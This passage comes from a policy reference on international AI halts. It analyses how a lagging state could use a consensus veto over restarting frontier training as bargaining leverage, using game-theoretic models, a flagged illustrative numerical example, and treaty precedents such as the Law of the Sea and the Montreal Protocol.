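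A halt would hurt the lagging state's own projects too. Chinese companies have built powerful models that are often cheaper to use than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). These companies are improving quickly, and a halt would stop them. The domestic chip industry that China is trying to build might also lose some of its most demanding customers when it needed them. On the other hand, the leader's companies could no longer release better products, so cheap models that are nearly as good might sell well. ChinaTalk doubts this would happen even if only the United States slowed down, and says the revenue American laboratories lost would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

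The leader would keep using the systems it had when the halt began, including for military purposes unless the agreement forbade it. If those systems gave it an advantage, the halt would preserve that advantage.

### Slowing down as a way to stay ahead

In his September essay, Amodei called for AI companies to slow the pace of improvement in their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI".

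The essay also warned that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States and the world, and it called for continued restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, the Los Angeles Times reported. Amodei wanted stronger protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) summed up the international part of his plan as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. In a paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028, Anthropic says that America and its allies should decide "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist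 Party] to catch up".

The Chinese government replied within two days. Asked about the essay, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. He did not say that the proposal was meant to lock in an American lead, but the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, came much closer to saying so. Its editorial dismissed the essay as a veiled call to contain China and described it as a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes that phrase to Xi Jinping, but the Los Angeles Times attributes it to the editorial. Alberto also quotes the Global Times as saying that the aim was to "uphold Washington’s monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and to exclude China from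 the governance of AI.

China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly of the AI industry, but it was answering a separate American charge that Chinese developers had distilled American models on a large scale. The evidence for the lock-in reading therefore comes mainly from a state newspaper, though official statements are compatible with it. The Foreign Ministry and the Global Times were also responding to a slowdown that Amodei meant to leave the American lead intact, so they might respond differently to a halt that treated both sides equally. The Chinese government also seems to worry about AI for its own reasons. The Los Angeles Times noted that the head of the Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

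In an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would consist of in practice if the United States wants it from China while restricting China's access to advanced chips.

Gan's model suggests that such restrictions would delay a follower by only about one to three months if it is free to advance. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which stands in for limits on hardware, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving diffusion, which stands in for better protection of algorithms, lengthens it to 14.9. Gan does not model what these measures would cost or whether they would work. Under a long freeze, limits on hardware would have more time to take effect, and the leader's stock of chips would grow faster than the laggard's. A halt combined with export controls could therefore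 leave China in a worse position than a freeze alone, even if neither side trained any new models.

### States with no frontier programme

Most countries are not competing to build frontier AI. Catching up with the leader is not a realistic motive for a state that has never trained a frontier model, and a halt of a year or two would not change that. Such a state may still have views on how long the halt should last.

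Safety is one reason a state that is behind might prolong a halt, because an accident with advanced AI could reach countries that had no part in building it. The Kenyan and Singaporean leaders who signed the September call for controls on frontier models showed some concern about such risks.

A halt may instead hurt a country that depends on foreign models, which would lose the next, better ones and get no new industry in return. China has presented itself as the supplier for such countries. In February 2025 Guo said that China helps developing countries build their capacity, supports open-source AI and makes AI services more accessible (The Nation, *China urges against drawing ‘ideological lines’ in AI development*). Xi has since called for a framework for governing AI among countries of the Global South. A government that relied on free Chinese models might follow China's lead on ending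 a halt, or might want training to restart as soon as possible so that it gets better models.

A state that is behind might also prolong a halt to keep its influence. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, warns that if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race, countries outside it could have less say over the rules. For such a country, a vote on the restart might be its only real power over the technology, and it would lose that power when the halt ended. India's objection to freezing the capability gap shows that the same motive can also lead a state to oppose a halt. None of these governments has had to vote on a restart, so how they would use a veto can only be inferred from their general interests.

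### When a laggard would want a long halt, a short one or none

A state that is behind would prefer no halt if it believed it was already catching up. It would also refuse a halt if it expected a strict freeze while chip controls continued, which is how the Global Times interpreted a much milder proposal.

A state that is behind would favour a short halt if the rules or leaks let it catch up and it had enough chips to keep pace afterwards. Most of the gain would come in the first year, and after catching up it would only lose growth by waiting longer. By Gan's figures, a state with as much computing power as the leader would need a halt of less than five months, even if it started six months behind.

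A state that is behind and fears AI itself might want a halt of two or three years. Gan's simulation puts the probability of a global catastrophe at 80% if both countries race and 27% after a joint twelve-month pause with continued safety research. The probability falls to 7% with a pause of 24 months, 2.3% with 36 and 1.5% with 48, so most of the benefit comes early. These figures assume that the first country to reach the end of the scale removes the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, the probability is still 79% after a 24-month pause. The simulation deliberately starts from a high level of risk, so it is better evidence that the benefit of waiting levels off than of how large the benefit is.

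A state that is behind has the strongest reason to prolong a halt if it can match the leader's models but not its chips. Each month of the halt delays a race it expects to lose and gives it more time to build a chip industry. If China is years behind in chips, it would have this incentive under a cap that lets it catch up legally. Under a strict freeze, it would have the incentive only if it expected the gap to widen once training resumed, and it would have to weigh that against staying in second place for longer.

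## Why does a consensus rule turn delay into bargaining power?

Under a consensus rule, a halt continues until every state agrees to end it, so a laggard that would gain from a longer halt can prolong it by refusing to agree. Economists and political scientists worked out most of this logic decades ago while studying committees, school budgets and trade talks. Each of their results applies to an AI halt only as far as the halt resembles what they studied.

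### The value of a single refusal

In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of a 1962 book on the economics of voting rules, Buchanan and Tullock argue that groups rarely require everyone's agreement because bargaining then takes more time and effort, even though unanimity ensures that no member expects to lose by a decision. When a deal would benefit everyone, there is usually a range of terms that all sides would accept. Each side wants the terms in that range that favor it most, so it pretends to want the deal less than it does.

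If two neighbours could create a surplus of 100 by cooperating, either could prevent it by refusing. Each one's consent is therefore worth the full 100 to the pair, and each can hold out for most of it. They are restrained by the fact that a neighbour who refuses gets nothing either. If a third neighbour must also agree, that restraint weakens. Each consent is still worth 100, but each person feels less responsible if the deal fails and is less sure that giving way would save it.

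Majority rule weakens a holdout because the others can replace him. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a zoning rule in some American towns, where owners of at least 20% of nearby properties must object to block an exception. A stubborn owner who wants a large payment risks not finding enough others to join his protest. If every owner had to consent, the most stubborn could try to collect the entire surplus.

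The leader and the laggard would also both gain from a safe restart, so they have a surplus to bargain over. But Buchanan and Tullock assume that the holdout loses by refusing and that waiting doesn't change how much each side can expect to get. Neither assumption holds in a halt that lets the laggard catch up, because refusing then improves its position. This removes the main restraint on stubbornness. They also assume that nobody can leave the group, which is less true of states in a treaty than of citizens in a town.

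The analysis suggests one way to lower the stakes. After two traders make a first exchange, they have less to gain from the next, and so less reason to haggle. Raising a FLOP limit in steps could likewise reduce what a lagging state could gain by objecting to each step.

### What happens if nobody agrees

A lagging state's bargaining position also depends on what happens if talks fail. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied local referendums on public spending, which 22 US states used at the time to set school taxes and budgets. An official body proposes a budget, and if the voters reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the officials want the largest budget that can pass, and that each voter accepts any proposal that leaves him at least as well off as the fallback.

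The officials can therefore get more when the fallback is worse. If rejecting the budget would leave the schools with no money, voters will approve far more than they would ideally spend. Romer and Rosenthal also describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Voters will pay for an expensive new bridge if the old one is in bad condition. The better the old bridge, the less they will approve, until they approve nothing.

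A change in Oregon's law allowed a test of this with real votes. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its proposed budget often fell back to a budget of zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, it could keep at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

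In a halt, the leader is like the officials and the laggard is like the voters. The halt is the fallback, provided that it continues by default. The better the laggard does while training is stopped, the fewer restart terms it will accept. A laggard that is steadily catching up is like voters with a sound old bridge, and might turn down an offer that it would have accepted if the halt were hurting it. The laggard also has more bargaining power than Romer and Rosenthal's voters, who face a single take-it-or-leave-it vote, because it can reject an offer, make its own and wait for the next session.

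If the halt expires unless renewed, failure to agree means a restart, which puts pressure on whichever state fears that most. Romer and Rosenthal made a similar point about proposals to make government programmes lapse unless Congress renewed them. Supporters hoped this would cut spending, but Romer and Rosenthal thought it might raise spending on programmes that a majority strongly wanted to keep, because agencies could use the threat of a zero budget. An expiry date could likewise let a leading state that cared little about safety demand concessions in return for extending the halt.

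### How many vetoes, and how far apart

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He later argued in *Veto Players* that policy becomes harder to change as veto players become more numerous or their views move further apart. By this reasoning, Finke's 33 signatories deciding by consensus would find it much harder to end a halt than the two-member Council in the MIRI draft.

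The distance between the parties' positions could matter more than the number of parties. Suppose the United States would accept a restart at a 2% risk of disaster and China only at 0.5%. A third member that would accept 1% would add no obstacle, because China would already be blocking any restart that member opposed. A third member that insisted on 0.1% could prolong the halt even after China was ready to restart. Tsebelis's theory explains deadlock within countries' political systems by the policies that veto players want. In a halt, a state might also object to a restart it found acceptable, because others would give it something in return for dropping its objection.

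### A worked example

The following example is this reference's own illustration. It uses invented numbers in arbitrary units, and no source has measured any of them.

In a simple example, a halt stays in force until both the leader and the laggard agree to end it. The safety work is done, so a longer halt would not improve safety. The laggard is 6 months behind, but the halt allows it to train up to the level the leader has already reached. It closes half a month of the gap each month and will catch up in 12 months. After the restart, the two states will divide a strategic prize worth 4, representing markets, military strength and influence. The laggard's share is 0.5 minus 0.05 for each month it is behind at the restart.

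If training restarts today, the laggard's share is 0.5 − (6 × 0.05) = 0.20, which is worth 0.80. If it restarts in a year, the laggard gets half the prize, worth 2.00. The laggard therefore gains 1.20 by waiting a year, or 0.10 a month, and the leader loses the same amount. Both also lose value by going without better AI, 0.04 a month for the laggard and 0.06 for the leader.

The laggard gains 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 a month from the delay, or 0.72 over the year. The leader loses 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 a month, or 1.92 over the year. The delay therefore benefits only the laggard, which can impose it, and leaves the two states worse off together by 0.10 a month, or 1.20 over the year.

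This also makes hold-up possible. The laggard would consent today in exchange for anything worth more than 0.72, and the leader would rather give up anything worth less than 1.92 than wait out the year. After six months those figures would fall to 0.36 and 0.96, because half the catching up would be done, so a laggard that wanted to trade its consent would do best to trade it early.

The result depends mainly on the 0.10, which is the size of the prize (4) times the share gained per month of gap closed (0.05) times the speed at which the gap closes (0.5). The first two depend on how much an AI lead turns out to be worth, which nobody knows. The rules of the halt largely determine the third.

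| Case | Laggard's gain from catching up, per month | Laggard's waiting cost, per month | Laggard's net result over 12 months | Leader's net result over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example as described | 0.10 | 0.04 | +0.72 | −1.92 |
| The gap closes by only 0.2 months a month | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | −1.20 |
| A strict freeze, in which the gap stays the same | 0 | 0.04 | −0.48 | −0.72 |
| Waiting costs the laggard more | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.24 | −1.92 |
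| The prize is worth 8 | 0.20 | 0.04 | +1.92 | −3.12 |

If waiting harms the laggard by more than 0.10 a month, it gains by agreeing at once. At 0.12, for example, it loses a net 0.02 for every month it refuses. It still has its veto, but would use it only as a bluff. Waiting could be this harmful if the laggard's economy badly needed better AI, or if its companies were losing customers during the halt.

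A steady rate of catching up is a simplification, because in Gan's model the gap closes fastest at the start. If the laggard followed that path and lost 0.04 a month by waiting, it would still hold out until it drew level, though the last few weeks would barely be worth it. If it lost 0.06 a month, it would settle after about nine months, with a gap of roughly three weeks left.

If the whole prize instead went to whichever state was ahead, with an even split only if they were level, the laggard would gain nothing by closing part of the gap. It would wait the full year, losing 0.48 to win a half-share worth 2.00, but only if it expected the halt to last that long. The example assumes that it would, and that the leader neither leaves nor cheats.

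### Holding out when delay hurts both sides

Under the strict freeze in the table, the laggard loses by waiting. It might still refuse to end the halt, hoping the leader would give in first. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models such contests. Two states prefer either of two deals to none, but disagree about which is better. Both lose more the longer they hold out, and the first to give in accepts the other's deal. They must then enforce it by threatening to stop cooperating if the other cheats.

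Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a cheater can expect retaliation. Fearon agreed that this helps to enforce a deal, but showed that it can make the deal harder to reach. If the terms will last for decades, better terms are worth more, and a few months of delay matter less by comparison. In the equilibrium with the longest delays, the expected time until agreement is

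*T* = *D* / (*r* (1 + *c₁* + *c₂* − *D*)).

*D* is the difference between the two deals, *c₁* and *c₂* are what each state loses per year without a deal, and *r* is the discount rate, the percentage by which a state values a benefit less for each year it has to wait. In one of Fearon's examples, *D* is 1, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10% a year. The formula gives an average delay of one year, with a 63% chance of agreement within the first year. The average delay would be two years at a discount rate of 5% and ten years at 1%.

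Fearon also concluded that the shorter the time a deal will matter, the sooner states settle. A laggard would therefore bargain hardest over restart terms that it expected to govern AI for a generation, such as access to the leader's models or limits on chips. If it thought new technology would soon make the terms irrelevant, it would have less reason to wait for better ones.

The theory only partly fits a halt. It assumes that both sides lose by waiting, which is true under a strict freeze or once the laggard has caught up. But while the laggard is still catching up, as in the main example, it gains by waiting and has no reason to give in. The theory also assumes that states expect any deal to be kept, since otherwise they would not bargain seriously over it. Finally, it allows only two possible deals. If states could propose any compromise and each knew how much the other lost by waiting,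 standard models would predict immediate agreement. When each side knows only its own losses, some models predict long delays and others do not.

When states don't know how much their rivals lose by waiting, they can also gain by seeming patient. In a second version of Fearon's model, each state knows only its own losses from waiting. States with smaller losses hold out longer, so refusing a deal for a while suggests that a state's losses are small. In the worked example, the leader might not know whether the laggard loses 0.04 or 0.12 a month by waiting. A laggard that loses 0.12 might refuse for some months in the hope that the leader would think it loses only 0.04 and make an offer.

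Trade negotiators have behaved much as Fearon predicted. In the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, governments made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. Fearon cites John W. Evans, who wrote a history of the talks, for the view that the Americans put off the final compromise until they were sure nobody would concede more. Two rounds later, the United States and the European Community let similar deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies. Congress extended the deadline, which suggests that a date the parties can easily move does little to end a standoff.

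The richer side can also use delay to bargain. In 1955, John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely. He called the greater American potential "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles was willing to bear the costs of the arms race because he thought the Soviet Union would give in first. The leading state in an AI halt might reason the same way if it believed the state behind had a greater need for new AI systems.

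Fearon offers these cases as illustrations and admits that complexity, scientific disagreement and domestic politics also slow negotiations. He did not test the theory statistically, because it is hard to measure how much governments value the future.

### Why states would choose consensus anyway

Governments often adopt a consensus rule even though they know it invites holdouts. NATO and the World Trade Organization both decide by unanimity. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli 2003, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006) traces this to weak enforcement. No police force can make a state carry out a decision it voted against, so the state will comply only if it would lose more by wrecking future cooperation than it would save by refusing now.

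In their model, a group of states votes again and again on joint actions that work only if everyone takes part. An outvoted state goes along if

*loss from complying* ≤ (δ / (1 − δ)) × *U*.

*U* is the average gain a state expects from each future vote, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state cares about the next vote compared with this one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three states vote on actions that bring each of them a benefit of 1. An action costs a supporter 0.5 and an opponent 1.5, and each state is equally likely to be either. *U* is then 0.125 under majority rule, twice its value under unanimity. But an outvoted state loses 0.5 by going along, which it will do only if δ is at least 0.8. If δ is 0.7, future cooperation is worth only about 0.29 to it, so it refuses and majority rule breaks down. Under unanimity no state has to act against its own interest,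 so the rule works even when states care little about the future.

Maggi and Morelli conclude that unanimity suits high-stakes decisions and organisations whose members have unstable governments, make few decisions together or often disagree. The European Union, for example, decides most matters by majority but requires unanimity for foreign policy and for admitting new members. A decision to restart frontier AI training would be rare and very high-stakes, and would probably divide rivals, so their theory seems to support consensus.

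Maggi and Morelli assume that the status quo needs no enforcement, because states maintain it by doing nothing. But an AI halt lasts only as long as every party refrains from something it could do. If the laggard blocks a restart, the leader must keep its chips idle against its will, which puts it in the position of an outvoted member. Weak enforcement is therefore a good reason to require everyone's consent to start or tighten a halt, but not to let a single objection prolong one. Their model also assumes that no state knows which side of future votes it will be on, whereas the parties to a halt would know from the first day who was ahead.

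In *Abiding by the Vote*, Schneider and Slantchev (2013) studied groups whose members may ignore both the result of a vote and their own vote. They identified two ways such groups could organise enforcement, neither clearly better than the other.

The stronger argument for requiring consensus on a restart is that it protects states from another state restarting too soon. The leader has a reason to declare the safety work finished, since in the worked example it loses 0.16 for every month it waits. If it could end the halt whenever it chose, it could undo much of the reduction in risk that a joint pause produces in Gan's simulation.

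The protection a veto gives matters most to states that distrust each other. Buchanan and Tullock observed that groups with sharp internal differences are least able to sustain the bargaining that near-unanimity requires, but their members refuse any other rule because they are the most afraid of what the others might do to them. That describes the United States and China fairly well. Buchanan and Tullock advised divided groups to make fewer decisions collectively, which for a halt would mean submitting fewer questions to the veto.

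A veto can also take the place of an easy way out. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that, among international organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses are more common in those that vote by majority than in those that require unanimity. They argue that weak states want a right of exit as insurance against decisions that hurt them. A laggard with a veto needs this insurance less. Without a veto, it might insist on being able to leave quickly, which would make the halt easier to break up.

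Giving every state a veto still leaves states subject to one another's power. Rae (1975), a political scientist who criticised the ideal of government by consent, argued that some vulnerability to the authority of others seems inescapable. Under a consensus rule, the laggard can block a restart it thinks reckless, but the leader must accept the laggard's refusal whatever the reason for it.

### Telling sincere doubts from strategic ones

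Objectors to a restart would cite safety whether they were sincere or strategic. There is a close parallel in the talks on SALT I, the 1972 agreements that limited American and Soviet missiles, when American officers objected that nobody could properly monitor Soviet compliance. Fearon writes that such objections were "often just acceptable cover for not liking the terms".

Doubts about verification can be real without deciding a state's position. In the 1950s, the Eisenhower administration rejected disarmament proposals as unenforceable, and the Soviet Union did refuse to let inspectors in. But the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whom Fearon cites, concluded that most American officials thought an arms buildup would serve US security better anyway, so settling their doubts would probably not have changed their position. Soviet motives were also mixed. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet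 leader, said he feared that inspectors would spy, and compared them to a mouse in a room with cheese. To a suspicious American that would have looked like an excuse, though Fearon treats the mistrust as genuine.

In Fearon's model, a refusal is informative because the side refusing loses something by it. In the worked example the laggard gains by refusing, so the leader can't learn from its refusal whether its doubts are sincere. The leader would learn more by proposing another six months of safety work during which the laggard also stopped training. The gap would then stop closing, and the laggard would lose 0.04 a month by waiting instead of gaining 0.06. A laggard with serious safety doubts might accept, while one that wanted time to catch up would look for a reason to decline. But a sincere government might also decline if it thought a freeze would leave it dangerously weak, or if it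 distrusted the inspectors who would check it.

Accepting compensation is also an ambiguous sign of whether a state's objection is sincere. A laggard that dropped its safety objection in return for chips would look as if it had never meant it. Maggi and Morelli note that when a group compensates members who vote no, a member that favours the action may vote no just to collect. But a state with moderate doubts could also reasonably accept compensation for bearing a risk, so the amount it demanded would not by itself show which kind of state it was.

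The leader's assurances are also hard to trust, because a leader that loses by waiting would call the work complete whether or not it was. In arms control, satellites could observe missile sites without anyone's permission by the early 1960s, which greatly weakened the argument that monitoring was impossible. No comparable tool exists for judging whether an alignment method will work on AI systems that nobody has built yet. Treaty criteria would narrow the dispute only as far as the parties could measure whether they had been met.

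The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. If the leader mistakes a strategic objection for a sincere one, it wastes up to a year, a loss of 1.92 in the worked example. If it mistakes a sincere and correct objection for a strategic one, it may restart training before the systems are safe.

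## What might a state demand in return for agreeing to restart?

China would probably ask for chips first. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway systems as almost theoretical and soon turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was the US national security adviser during the talks, said in 2026 that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The newspaper named only American officials, and Chinese officials might describe the meeting differently.

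China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 makes "shared benefits" one of three basic principles and promises poorer countries infrastructure and access to AI products, as Dennis, Manning and colleagues note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025). It also objects to technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, terms that fit American chip controls. China would therefore be asking the United States for technology while also facing requests for it from poorer countries.

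States behind in AI might demand access to infrastructure, training data and computing power. Many states in the Global South put such access ahead of writing their own rules, according to Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China with more than 140 co-sponsors, that called for help in building AI capacity. None of these governments has linked its requests to a halt, so it is unclear which requests they would make a condition of signing.

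### What each concession would do

Research on sharing the benefits of AI mostly concerns economic development or ways to draw states into an agreement. For example, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that distributing AI resources could persuade states behind the frontier to sign a treaty. Getting states to agree to end a halt is a different aim, but the leading state would have much the same things to offer. It would want to know whether it could take a concession back, whether the concession would narrow its lead, and whether it would spread dangerous capabilities. The table gives rough answers, inferred mainly from what Dennis and colleagues say about each form of sharing.

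| Concession | Can the leader withdraw it later? | Does it narrow the gap? | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed chip export controls | It can stop future sales but not recover delivered chips | Yes, and the effect lasts after the restart | Yes, unless the chips have built-in usage controls |
| A quota of computing power in the leader's data centres | Yes | Depends on the size of the quota | Little, if the provider checks what users run |
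| Access to the leader's models | Yes | Somewhat, through distillation | Some, though the developer can limit misuse |
| Model weights | No | Yes, almost at once | Yes, more than any other item |
| Training methods | No | Yes, if the laggard has the chips to use them | Yes |
| A seat in a joint project | It can remove the member but not what its staff have learned | Yes, if the seat includes technical work | Depends on what members may see |
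| A share of revenue | Yes | Little, unless the money can buy chips | Little |

Chips are the most obvious request because Chinese developers are short of them. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories have complained openly about the shortage and that some doubt they will ever catch up. But catching up much faster would take a great many chips. Under Gan's formula, doubling the speed of the follower's own research would cut its catch-up time from twelve months to about eight but require four times as much computing power. Doubling the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would save about as much time, so a full account of the leader's training methods might be worth as much as a very large delivery of chips.

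The chips would keep speeding up research after the restart, so a state that was behind and expected a long race would want them even if the methods would let it catch up sooner.

A quota of computing power is safer for the leader. Dennis and colleagues point out that a provider can grant, adjust or cut off computing power rented over the internet, and could classify customers' work to check that nobody is training a dangerous model. Access to finished models is similar, because the developer keeps the model on its own machines and limits how far users can modify it. Such access would be a real concession to China, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded it from their services in January 2025. Chinese developers could, however, use the access to distil the models.

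The leader could not take back weights or training methods once it had shared them. Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Methods are harder to use because they require chips, data and skilled engineers. China has the engineers, but a country like India might gain much less from the methods, since reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained there in 2022 stayed.

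Proposals for joint projects offer members influence as well as technology. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) argues that membership would appeal to states that would otherwise be sidelined in a race, and proposes sharing the profits among members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would develop or buy AI systems and distribute them, which could reduce the disadvantage of falling behind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), however, argues that a project led by the United States would probably notify or consult its partners without giving them a right to decide. It cites the wartime atomic bomb project, after which Britain and Canada were shut out of decisions and denied access to the bomb.

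Of the things a state might demand, money spreads AI capability the least. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could also tax AI companies and spend the proceeds abroad. But such promises have a poor record. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned the excess to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the arrangement.

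This record would influence what the laggard asked for. Dennis and colleagues warn that states may end up more dependent than before if a leading state withdraws benefits they have come to rely on. A laggard that expected this would prefer delivered chips, weights or methods to a rented quota or a share of revenue. The concessions that are safest for the leader are the least valuable to a government that distrusts it, so the two sides might fail to agree on terms even if both wanted a deal.

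### The seabed miners who stayed out

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea included a demand for technology, and the states that had the technology refused to join. The Convention declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. It created an International Seabed Authority to license mining and a public company, the Enterprise, to mine for the Authority. The Enterprise had no equipment or experience, so under Article 5 of Annex III, every mining contract obliged the contractor to supply its mining technology to the Enterprise if the Authority asked. The contractor had to do so on fair and reasonable commercial terms, but only if the Enterprise could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. Developing countries that applied to mine certain reserved areas could claim the same help. The obligation would apply until ten years after the Enterprise began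 commercial production.

The conference that wrote the Convention tried to decide everything by consensus. On 23 April 1982 it concluded that it had exhausted all efforts to reach one, and a week later it held a vote at the request of the United States, according to the United Nations (2025). The United States lost by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. It then declined to sign, as did Britain and West Germany. President Ronald Reagan's objections had included the forced transfer of private technology, limits on seabed production, and amendments that could bind the United States without its approval.

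By late 1993 enough states had ratified the Convention to bring it into force a year later, but almost all were developing countries. The Authority was about to open without most of the states that could fund it or mine the seabed, so governments negotiated a second treaty, the 1994 Implementation Agreement, to bring them in. According to ChanRobles Virtual Law Library's *Section 5. Transfer of Technology*, an online copy of the relevant part, the Enterprise and developing states must seek mining technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If that fails, the Authority may ask contractors and their governments to cooperate. The section also provides that Article 5 of Annex III "shall not apply".

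Germany joined in 1994, France and Japan in 1996, and Britain in 1997. The United States signed the Agreement but has never ratified the Convention. Developing states gave up the clause when nobody had yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so they lost little in practice.

### The fund that brought in China and India

The negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, faced the opposite problem of persuading states to accept limits rather than lift them. Most industrial states joined, but China and India stayed out at first. Both expected to make many more refrigerators, and their growing use of the chemicals could have undone much of what the other countries achieved. The Protocol let developing countries that used little of the chemicals delay their cuts by ten years, but it did not pay for their switch to other chemicals.

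In May 1990 the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) proposed a fund to cover developing countries' incremental costs, meaning the extra cost of complying with the Montreal Protocol. Under UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), the fund would operate from 1991 to 1993 and cover all agreed incremental costs. The parties met in London that June and added the financial mechanism to the Protocol as Article 10. They set the fund at $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more as other countries joined.

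They also added a duty to share technology. Under UNEP's *Article 10A*, each party must take "every practicable step" to transfer the best available safe substitutes quickly and on "fair and most favourable conditions". Under a new provision in Article 5, a developing country that could not make its cuts because the money or technology was inadequate could notify the other parties, who then had to decide what to do.

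China joined the Protocol on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. UNEP's *Status of ratification/accession/acceptance/approval of the agreements* (2004) shows that each accepted the London Amendment on the day it joined, which suggests that the new terms mattered to them. But the fund was probably not their only reason for joining, since the Protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it. Mexico, Egypt and Kenya had ratified in 1988, before the fund existed.

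The Protocol also helped many developing countries create better conditions for technology transfer, according to GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, part of a report by the UN's climate panel. The report describes large-scale smuggling of the banned chemicals into the United States and the European Union.

### Why one demand failed and the other worked

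The seabed treaty and the Montreal Protocol both promised technology on fair terms, but for different purposes. Seabed miners would have had to equip a competitor. The Montreal parties supplied substitutes, which helped recipients give up the restricted activity and created new markets for the companies that made them. Governments contributed to the Montreal fund, while the seabed clause could have forced a company to share equipment it had paid to develop.

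The leaders also had different alternatives to an agreement. The United States could do without the seabed treaty and had passed its own law in 1980 to license seabed mining. But no country could protect the ozone layer alone, so industrial states had a strong reason to pay China and India to take part.

If an AI halt ended by consensus, the leader would need the laggard's agreement, as the industrial states needed China's. But chips, weights and training methods would help the laggard do what the halt restricted, as mining technology would have helped the Enterprise. The closest equivalent to a safe substitute might be AI built for a single purpose. The draft by Scher and colleagues encourages safe, application-specific uses such as self-driving cars, and the leader could offer help with these. It could also share AI for defence against cyberattacks. Dennis and colleagues note that the United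 States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions, because both countries benefit. It is doubtful that China would accept such help instead of chips, given what its delegation reportedly raised in Geneva.

### Extortion or compensation?

If a lagging state demanded chips in return for its vote to restart, the leading state might well call it extortion, since the parties would have stopped for safety and the danger would have passed. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China says it is behind and then wins easier terms, as in the talks on its entry to the World Trade Organization. Washington now believes some of these agreements put American companies at a disadvantage. Transferring the chips could also make the world less safe. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology gives a lagging state a better chance of winning, and so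 draws it into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

The opposing view is that a state behind in AI is owed something, because it has given up years of development at the request of others and an accident with the leader's systems could harm its people. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, stress that states develop and govern AI within existing imbalances of power. Leading states exploit those imbalances too. Dennis and colleagues warn that states with control over AI could use it to extract concessions, as countries that control oil have done. A government that restricts chip sales to influence China's conduct has weak grounds to object if China refuses to vote for a restart until its demands are met.

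Both views have some merit, but the case for compensation does not depend on a veto. Kenya and China would both bear the risk of an accident, yet under the draft by Scher and colleagues only China could demand something in return for its consent. A fair scheme would compensate both. Compensation for lost development would also be due during the halt, not when it ended. And a state worried about accidents would have more reason to ask for inspection rights or better defences than for chips to build the same systems. If it demanded more as the leading state grew more impatient, although its own losses had not changed, it would be exploiting its veto. Fairness is therefore a reason to share the benefits of AI widely, but it gives little reason to make that sharing a condition of the vote to restart.

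### Why the timing of the payment matters

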